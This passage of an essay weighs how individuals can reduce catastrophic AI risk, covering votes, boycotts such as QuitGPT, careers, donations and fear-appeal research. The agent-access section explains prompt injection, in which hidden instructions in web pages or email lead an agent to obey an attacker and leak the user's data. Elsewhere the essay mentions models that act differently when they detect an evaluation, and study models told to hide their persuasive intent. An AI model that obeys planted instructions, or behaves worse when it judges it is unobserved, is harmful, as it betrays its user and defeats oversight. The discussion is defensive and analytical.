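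Wiblin replies that the United States could slow China down too. It could share technical evidence of the danger, offer concessions such as looser export controls on chips, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Sharing evidence could begin alongside a domestic law, but sabotage might start a conflict that carries its own risk of catastrophe. Wiblin thinks a treaty would be much easier to reach if China also saw the race as unacceptably dangerous. If someone favours American rules because she expects a treaty, her argument depends on how likely that treaty is.

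### Which rules people prefer, and what they know about them

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 in the United States. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected the choice.

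Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Americans strongly preferred safety and preferred government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, though they favoured government authority more. If Gilens and Page are right about who has influence, their weaker preference for safety is a small reason to expect weaker safety rules than most people would choose.

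Hashim and colleagues mention a more recent poll, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The SAFE draft fits this finding best, since it is the only one that would let the regulator limit the growth of capabilities. But people can favour a slowdown without having a view on whether a regulator should measure capabilities, computing power or something else, and that choice would affect how well the limit worked.

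The preference for safety is real but too general to favor one bill over another. All three bills are national, give the government authority and put safety ahead of speed, so an American could hold exactly the preferences that Lundgren and Tallberg found and still not know which one to support. The survey also didn't cover catastrophe or models that escape control. Someone might want strict rules on AI in policing because she fears surveillance, but that wouldn't settle whether she should support testing frontier models before internal use.

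People who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation in the seven-country survey, which is some evidence against the idea that the public wants rules only because it doesn't understand the technology. But knowing about AI is different from knowing about the proposed rules, and older German data separate the two. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Awareness of the EU's rules depended mostly on people's interest in AI and whether they had looked for information, while support for legal requirements depended strongly on their politics and whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate.

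Political ideology made no difference to support for regulation in the later survey. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so this doesn't show that opinion became less partisan between 2023 and 2025. The result does suggest that people's general wish for regulation may be less partisan than their judgement of a particular law, which they will often hear about from politicians they already like or dislike. For example, a Republican in Utah might view the SAFE draft more favourably after hearing that Maloy supports it, without learning anything about its contents.

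Few people have time to read three bills, and someone who trusts Maloy on other matters may choose better by following her than by spending an hour with the text. But following a trusted politician fails when the politician has missed an important clause. Bullock objected to one part of the Great American AI Act, a long bill, and two sentences would have been enough to explain the objection to a voter.

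## Choosing products, jobs and investments

AI companies need customers, staff and investors, and people in any of these roles can withdraw their support without going through a politician. A subscriber can cancel, an engineer can resign and a saver can sell her shares. But someone else may take their place, and people who leave often move their support to another company that builds the same kind of AI.

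### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. Its early supporters had political reasons. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, many organisers acted after learning about donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Others acted because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. At that stage the organisers counted just over 17,000 pledges.

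The QuitGPT campaign grew much faster after February 28, when OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within days QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, though FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that this figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media.

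Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, February 28 | Up 295% on the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT, February 28 | Down 13% on the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT, March 1 | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT, March 2 | Up 3% on the day before |
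| US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, February 28 | Up 51% on the day before |

Uninstalls can quadruple without many users leaving, because few people uninstall an app on a normal day. The 13% fall came on a Saturday, when fewer people are at work, which may explain part of it. On March 2, Claude passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

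OpenAI kept growing. Just before the Pentagon deal, it had about 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers (eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026)). By May it had more than a billion monthly users (The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026)). Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter and nearly 50% in the third, to $10 billion, its finance chief told an interviewer (财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026)).

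The boycott may still have cost OpenAI something, since revenue might have grown faster without it. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) estimates that OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month if 10 million users left and 5% of them had been paying. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026 (Alberto puts it at 0.33%). Boycotters may be more likely than other users to have been paying, but even if all 2.5 million supporters had been paying $20 a month, the loss would have been $600 million a year, or 2% of the hoped-for revenue.

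The boycott's effect is hard to separate from changes that were already happening. Alberto points out that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69% to 45% in the year before the Pentagon deal, as rivals improved. Claude's paying customers in the US increased by about 75% between January and mid-May, with a spike in March, and The Next Web notes that the growth continued after the spike. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses a panel of shoppers' email receipts. Of the people who were paying for both services in December 2025, about 25% had kept only Claude by the end of June, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. Some may have left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, and others may have preferred Claude and stopped paying for both, but YipitData warns that its figures can't show the cause.

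Boycotts can also work by embarrassing a company. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King found that American companies were more likely to give in to a boycott when it attracted a lot of media attention and their reputation had already declined. QuitGPT attracted attention, and it was still campaigning in June, when reports emerged that OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). But an embarrassed company tries to fix whatever embarrassed it, and OpenAI could have satisfied most of these boycotters by dropping a contract or a donation, without doing anything about loss of control.

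### What one subscription is worth

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, about 2.4 billionths of that.

A tiny share of a huge effect can still be worth having, as with votes. Suppose that taking away all $100 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, saving 3.3 million American lives on average, and that each dollar contributes equally. Suppose also that moving all of OpenAI's revenue, about $50 billion a year, to a safer rival would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented, like those for votes and calls, but they allow a comparison.

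| What the subscriber does | Assumption | American lives saved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | Nobody replaces her money | 0.0079 |
| Cancels | Other customers replace 95% of it | 0.0004 |
| Switches to a rival | She is certain the rival is safer | 0.0016 |
| Switches to a rival | She is 60% confident the rival is safer | 0.0003 |

The first row is slightly better than an average vote for president, at 0.0055. The second is much worse but probably closer to the truth, because when a household cancels, OpenAI can use the freed computing power to serve a business. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told investors that the company now earned more from businesses than from consumers, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

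Someone who uses ChatGPT for free takes less revenue from OpenAI by quitting than a subscriber does. OpenAI pays for the computing power she uses and tries to recover the cost by showing advertisements, so it may save money when she leaves. Her leaving does lower the number of users it can report to investors.

Cancelling is at least easy for her. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chatbots, found that people routinely use two or three of them and concluded that switching is easy. The historian Rutger Bregman, whom Alberto quotes, thinks QuitGPT has potential because past boycotts succeeded when they had a clear target and buyers had good alternatives. But good alternatives also mean that most boycotters will keep paying for frontier AI, and moving $240 from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't change the combined $100 billion.

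### Whether a purchase can be too small to matter

The table assumes that each cancelled subscription produces a proportional share of the total effect. Philosophers have debated this assumption for years, mostly in relation to buying meat.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that a purchase can have an effect on average even when most purchases change nothing. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25, most customers have no effect on his order, but one in 25 triggers it and causes the farm to supply 25 more chickens. A shopper who doesn't know whether she is that customer has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so on average she affects one. In the same way, if an AI company orders another rack of chips for every 10,000 subscribers, each subscriber has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an order that serves 10,000 people.

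Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold food and suppliers hold stock, so small changes in sales don't reach the farm. A shopper may have good reason to believe that sales are far from any level at which anyone would change an order. Her expected effect is then far below average, just as a voter in a safe seat is far less likely than the average voter to decide an election.

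Suppose an AI company expects 50 million subscribers, give or take a million, and would cut its next chip order only if the number fell below 45 million. One cancellation would have almost no chance of changing the order. If the company instead adjusted its order for every 10,000 subscribers, it would always be close to some threshold, and Kagan's argument from averages would hold. Forlini reports that Anthropic has been signing billion-dollar deals for computing power that may not pay off. A company that has already committed the money can't respond to this month's cancellations by buying fewer chips. This supports Budolfson's argument in the short run, though weak sales could still make the company's next deal smaller.

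Economists who study food find effects between these extremes. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimate that giving up one egg reduces production by about 0.91 eggs, and giving up a pound of milk reduces it by about 0.56 pounds. Other people buy the rest because the price drops. But Norwood and Lusk based these estimates on how whole markets respond to price and assumed that one shopper causes a proportional share of that response. Budolfson disputes that assumption, so their figures can't settle the argument. They do show that a critic of Kagan has to explain how a million cancellations could reduce production if no single cancellation had any chance of doing so.

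Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Whether it helps depends on whether the result might still fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. Joining a boycott of OpenAI therefore helps if the boycott could force the company to change its conduct but could also fail for lack of boycotters. Cancelling a subscription doesn't help if OpenAI would behave the same however many households left.

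Nefsky's account fits how people talk about joint efforts, but it doesn't establish how strong a reason each person has to help. A woman with one free evening could move her files to another chatbot or prepare for a visit to her representative. Both could count as helping in Nefsky's sense. To choose between them, she has to estimate how much each is likely to achieve, and Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how to do that.

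### What buyers can learn about safety

A buyer who wants to reward the safer company has to work out which one is safer. AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in safety tests. These can run to hundreds of pages, and the company usually chooses the tests and writes up the results. A model that behaves well in a test may also behave worse when it judges that the situation is real. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that frontier models could tell tests from real use much better than chance.

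Ratings by outsiders are easier to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control.

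A buyer could learn from these grades that Meta was doing less than Anthropic, and she might reasonably choose differently between the two as a result. She would learn much less from the difference between a C+ and a C. The grades cover what companies have published and promised, but she needs to know what the companies would do in a crisis, with a rival a month ahead. No rating measures the chance that a company's next model will escape control, whereas a radon test does measure the gas that harms people.

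Many people who switched in March seem to have relied on another signal, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The company gave something up by refusing, so the refusal is better evidence of its character than a promise. But the refusal was about surveillance and weapons, not the plan for aligning superintelligence that Hubinger said Anthropic still lacked. The company was also using its customers' money to race to build more capable models. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Forlini, up 1,300% from a year earlier.

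Supporters of switching reply that rewarding the more careful company puts pressure on the others to copy it, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". This works only if the other companies know why customers left, so someone who cancels over safety can help by saying so in the cancellation form, which takes a minute.

### Giving an AI agent access to accounts

An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by reading her email, booking a flight and paying for it through accounts she has connected. The user has to decide how much access to give it, and information can improve that decision.

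The ordinary danger of using an AI agent is data theft. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and that an AI system that reads them may obey the attacker instead of the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that the danger is greatest when an agent can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out, because an attacker can then get it to leak the user's secrets. Removing any one of these abilities blocks that kind of theft. For instance, a user could let an agent without internet access read her bank statements, and use a separate agent for shopping.

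Spending limits help too. Suppose an agent with full access to a bank account has a 1% chance each year of losing $5,000 through an attack or a mistake, for an expected loss of $50 a year. Giving it a separate card with only $200 on it cuts the expected loss to $2, which is worthwhile unless the user would pay more than $48 a year to avoid the inconvenience. She can also have the agent ask before each payment, though people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

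These private protective actions guard against losses far short of catastrophe. Widespread access could also contribute to a catastrophe, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. If 10 million people let the same company's agent spend up to $500 without asking, a model that escaped control could move $5 billion without anyone's approval. One cautious household reduces that total by $500, while a bank or regulator could remove most of it at once by requiring agents to get approval for large payments.

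### Whether small steps weaken support for larger ones

Someone who cancels ChatGPT may feel that she has done her part and then not call her representative. On the more pessimistic assumptions used so far, cancelling saves 0.0004 lives on average and a call saves 0.0066, so cancelling would do more harm than good if it made her more than 6 percentage points less likely to call.

Research on climate change shows that this can happen. Seth Werfel ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when the government was urging households to save electricity. He asked a random group to report the energy-saving steps they had taken, and they were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect was larger among people who had taken more steps. He suggests in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate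 change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017) that listing their efforts made people see individual action as more important relative to regulation.

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect for a nudge, a policy that changes how choices are presented but leaves people free to choose. The nudge signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax fell when the nudge was also on offer. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

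Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that behavioural scientists have concentrated on changing individuals (the i-frame) when the main causes of a problem lie in laws and markets (the s-frame), and that companies encourage this because it draws attention away from regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. An AI company facing strict laws might likewise prefer the public to argue about which chatbot to buy.

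Others doubt that small steps usually weaken support for policy. Cass Sunstein, who helped to develop the idea of nudges, replied in *The Rhetoric of Reaction Redux* (2022) that governments can use nudges and taxes together, and that people have long opposed reforms by warning that they will backfire. *Moderating spillover* (2021), by Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber, reports that in the United States, focusing people on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Werfel's result did not generally carry over, perhaps because Japanese households had just made an unusual national effort to save power and so found it easier to believe they had done enough.

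The danger is probably lower with a boycott than with saving electricity. A person can switch off lights without thinking about politics, but people joined QuitGPT because they were angry about political donations and a military contract. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) lists the campaign alongside marches and efforts to pass new laws, and some of the same people may have taken part in all of them. The more worrying case is someone who quietly switches to a chatbot with a good reputation for safety and then stops thinking about the subject. It seems sensible to tell her plainly how little the switch achieves, as this remedy worked for Hagmann and colleagues.

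### People who work in AI, or could

By Wiblin's count, a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and their decisions about whether to keep doing so matter much more than a customer's decision about a subscription. If there are 3,000 of them and one resigns, the effort loses a three-thousandth of its expertise. If her replacement is 90% as good, it loses a thirty-thousandth, which is still about 14,000 times as large as one subscription's share of revenue. Expertise and revenue aren't interchangeable, but the difference is so large that the expert's decision would still matter more even if these estimates were far off.

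Some of them have left. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, advised others to leave in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

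The case for leaving an AI company is strongest for people who make models more capable, since they are adding to the danger they fear. The decision is harder for safety researchers. A company can point to a respected safety team when it asks customers and legislators for trust, so a researcher may be lending credibility to a project she thinks is reckless. She may also struggle to speak freely about an employer whose shares make up most of her wealth.

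One argument for staying is that if everyone who worries about catastrophe resigns, people who don't worry will make the decisions, perhaps in the year when those decisions matter most. Insiders can also study models that the company hasn't released, and may be the first to notice that one is deceiving its developers. And only current staff can take part in a refusal to continue, such as the pause by staff agreement that Christiano thinks possible. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the risk.

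Both sides rely on guesses about what other people will do. Suppose a safety researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster if she stays at her company. If the company would replace her with someone equally careful, she adds almost nothing by staying and should go wherever else she is useful. If it would leave the post empty, that chance is lost when she leaves. She can learn something about which is more likely by asking what happened to the work of the last few people who left.

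Resigning can also inform the public, as Coxon's resignation did by prompting Hubinger's post. Later resignations will get less attention than the first, unless the person leaving reveals something new. A researcher who plans to stay can increase her influence by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling her managers. Otherwise she may accept each small step because it is only slightly worse than the one before.

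Students and engineers who could enter the field have more freedom than people who would have to quit a job in it. They can work for independent testers, universities or the government. If Congress created a regulator, it would need people who can examine frontier models, and a skilled evaluator might be harder to replace there than at a company that thousands of people want to join.

### Everyone else at work

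Most people can't move into full-time work on AI risk, and for a nurse or a bus driver, changing employers wouldn't affect the risk. But some people can do more in the job they already have. A manager who chooses an AI supplier for 5,000 employees at $240 each controls $1.2 million a year, as much as 5,000 households each spending that amount. She can also ask suppliers for things no household could, such as the results of outside safety tests, and require them in the contract.

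Workers can also bargain together. Early in 2026, about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike, partly over AI, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that they won safeguards on AI in their contracts for the first time. Such clauses govern how a hospital uses AI, so they would do little to stop an AI takeover. But negotiating them gives workers practice in organising and makes their union more credible when it lobbies on frontier AI.

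Talking openly about AI risk at work can also matter because, as Wiblin notes, it may lead an acquaintance to take a full-time job in the field. If one listener in 1,000 did so, and that job were worth 10,000 calls to Congress, speaking to each listener would be worth ten calls on average. Both numbers are guesses, and the second would vary enormously with the person and the job.

### Donations and pensions

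A person who cancels a subscription could donate the $240 instead. For a group that spends $2 million a year, that is about 1/8,000 of the budget. This share is some 50,000 times larger than the share $240 makes up of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. The group may achieve nothing, and a donor, like a caller, has to judge whether the rules the group presses for are the right ones.

Shares have become relevant to ordinary savers only recently. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). People who bought shares in that sale funded the company directly, but those who buy now pay the seller and support the company only indirectly, by helping to keep the share price high. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*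 (2021), estimate that when investors avoid companies on ethical grounds, other investors buy the shares, so the companies' cost of raising money changes too little to affect what they do.

Many savers will soon own shares in Anthropic without choosing to. The company joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy it (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). FitzGerald (2026) says in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* that funds tracking the S&P 500 won't hold it until late 2027 at the earliest. A saver who objects to owning it could move from a Nasdaq-100 fund to an S&P 500 fund for about a year. This would keep her money out of something she thinks is wrong, which may be reason enough to switch, but it is unlikely to make anyone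 safer.

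## Whether people act on a risk they feel unable to change

Most of the actions described so far have only a small chance of changing anything. People who sense this may decide not to act, and may also stop thinking about the danger. Psychologists study this response through efficacy beliefs, or beliefs about whether an action is possible and whether it works.

| Belief | About radon | About pressing for AI regulation |
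|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy: I can do it | I can buy a kit and hire a contractor | I can phone my representative's office |
| Response efficacy: it works | A pipe and a fan will clear the gas | My call will make her more likely to back a bill that lowers the risk |
| Collective efficacy: we can succeed | Not needed | Enough of us will call to get the bill passed |

People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, described in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. These respondents have low self-efficacy about avoiding AI themselves, but they might still think that voters could change how companies build it.

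Someone who doubts that her call to Congress matters may be nearly right. Under the assumptions used earlier, one call has between a 1 in 400 and a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing a member's vote. But even a chance that small can be worth spending ten minutes on.

Confidence in the group can also lead people to stay at home. Before a 2016 democracy march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told a random group of university students how many of their fellow students planned to go. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that those who had underestimated this number became less likely to attend. A campaign that tells people victory is certain may therefore discourage some of them from taking part.

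### Fear with and without a remedy

Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) sets out the best-known account of how fear and efficacy combine. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether they could do what the message recommends and whether that would work. People who believe both try to control the danger, for instance by testing their house for radon. Those who doubt either try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the risk or get annoyed with whoever raised it.

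Hubinger's post presented a strong threat but no recommended response, so Witte's model predicts that many frightened readers would decide he was exaggerating or stop reading about AI. If Witte is right, giving readers an estimate they can't act on may make them less willing to listen when somebody later offers them something they can do.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support part of the model. Witte and Mike Allen found in 2000 that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also made a strong case for efficacy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used stricter criteria, counting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy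 was high.

The largest of these analyses, *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. It combined effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The figure was about 67% when the message included a statement about efficacy and 58% when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

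That last result counts against Witte's prediction that fear without a remedy drives people away. But many of these studies concerned health, where people often know the remedy already. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows she could quit, even if the leaflet doesn't say so. Few people who read about an AI takeover know of a comparable remedy. They are probably closer to the low-efficacy groups in the six strict experiments, who didn't respond to a stronger threat. A warning about AI that offers no remedy may therefore do little harm to later efforts, but it is unlikely to produce much action.

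Witte's model also deals mainly with people protecting themselves. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled studies of collective action and found that people were more likely to take part if they felt an injustice, believed the group could succeed and identified with the group. A more recent experiment on climate change, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 American adults. Advocacy rose most when an intervention aroused both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. That fits Witte's pairing of threat and remedy, though a person can feel hopeful without believing that any particular action works.

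### How people rank warnings about AI

To find out which AI risks might move Americans to act, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

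This method ranks messages well but can't show how many people would act on them. Suppose the jobs message would lead 3% of readers to call a representative and the extinction message 2%. If everyone could tell that the jobs message was slightly stronger, they would pick it every time, and a small difference would look enormous in the scores. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, and it didn't measure whether anyone acted.

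A British trial did include a real action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomised, preregistered experiment in which 3,467 adults read about AI harms. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the results as scores for willingness to act. The table shows these scores beside the American ranking.

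| Harm from AI | Rank among six themes, United States | Score, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st | 58 |
| Children | 2nd | No separate score |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3rd | No score in the post |
| Extinction | 6th | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated the scores. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scaled the rest to it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that people who read about the environment were seven times as likely to sign anything.

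By the end of the trial, more than 860 participants, over a quarter of the total, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This shows that many people will take a small step when someone offers it to them. But the figure combines everyone in the trial, so it doesn't reveal whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Such a difference would also be hard to detect. The Lab planned eight experimental conditions in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. If the trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and signing rates in two groups would need to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

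Extinction ranked last in both studies, which makes the result more believable than either study alone would. The studies agree less about what ranks first. Jobs led in the American study, which didn't test environmental harm, but scored only 58 in Britain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, so the lower British score probably doesn't mean that people there are unworried about jobs. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, and this belief may have kept them from seeking political solutions.

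The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the Lab also found a gap between worry and readiness to act. In the Lab's findings, AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, but environmental harm did the most to mobilise people.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also cause an AI catastrophe, ranked third, ahead of messages about extinction. The low score for extinction therefore doesn't extend to every message about mass death, though the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised their score.

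### Warnings that changed what people believed

People can be persuaded by a warning without acting on it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

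This is good evidence that, at least in the short run, extinction warnings don't draw attention away from problems like biased algorithms, which critics had feared they would. It also counts against the strongest form of Witte's prediction, because readers who dealt with their fear by denying the risk should have reported less concern. But a headline may be too mild to cause that reaction, and the experiments didn't follow people for months to see who stopped reading news about AI.

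A longer presentation had a similar effect on a friendlier audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

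People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. This makes the rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, look larger than it was. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

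These people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. The comparison leaves out about half the audience, there was no control group, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker. Above all, the survey didn't measure whether anyone acted, and people can leave a talk convinced that AI will probably kill everyone and still do nothing about it.

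### Conversations that led to signatures

Two large British experiments measured belief and action together. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 adults and had most of them talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates.

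The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. None of the petitions concerned AI catastrophe, but one in the first experiment called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war. The effects were fairly consistent across the eight petitions, so the prospect of mass death doesn't by itself stop people from signing.

The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero, across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies, which chance could easily produce. With so few points to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Still, in the clearest example, telling the model to fill the conversation with facts about the issue was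 among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

One reason is that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. Most people already want stricter rules on AI, so a campaigner who spends her time convincing doubters may be focusing on the smaller group. The larger group may need only a clear request.

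*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) offers some evidence from a trial rather than a survey. In the trial, which involved the climate group Extinction Rebellion and over 350,000 Facebook users, telling people to come to a local climate talk drew more clicks than asking them. The trial didn't measure attendance, and plenty of people who click on an event never go.

Participants' time was the main expense in the British experiments. They were paid about £12 an hour, so a seven-minute conversation cost £1.40, and each extra signature cost roughly £7 to £11 in conversation time alone. Few people would talk to a campaigner's chatbot for seven minutes without pay. The researchers also told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, which a campaign that wants to keep people's trust shouldn't copy. Signing a petition is about the easiest civic action, so the results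 may not apply to visiting a representative.

### Whether powerlessness explains extinction's low score

The forum post offers an explanation close to Witte's, that an outcome in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless. It contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The petition gathered over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. Opponents of a data centre usually know which council will decide and when it meets, and they can point to other towns that won, so their response efficacy and collective efficacy should both be high.

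The comparison is biased in favour of the data-centre campaign, because signing a petition is far easier than crossing London to march, and the post picked a petition that succeeded. Data centres also differ from extinction in ways unrelated to efficacy. According to the post, the Lab's trial found that people were readier to act when a harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for, and that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. A company's plan to build a data centre next to a school fits all three findings.

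PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, which found that outrage helped posts about the petitions spread but didn't always lead people to sign.

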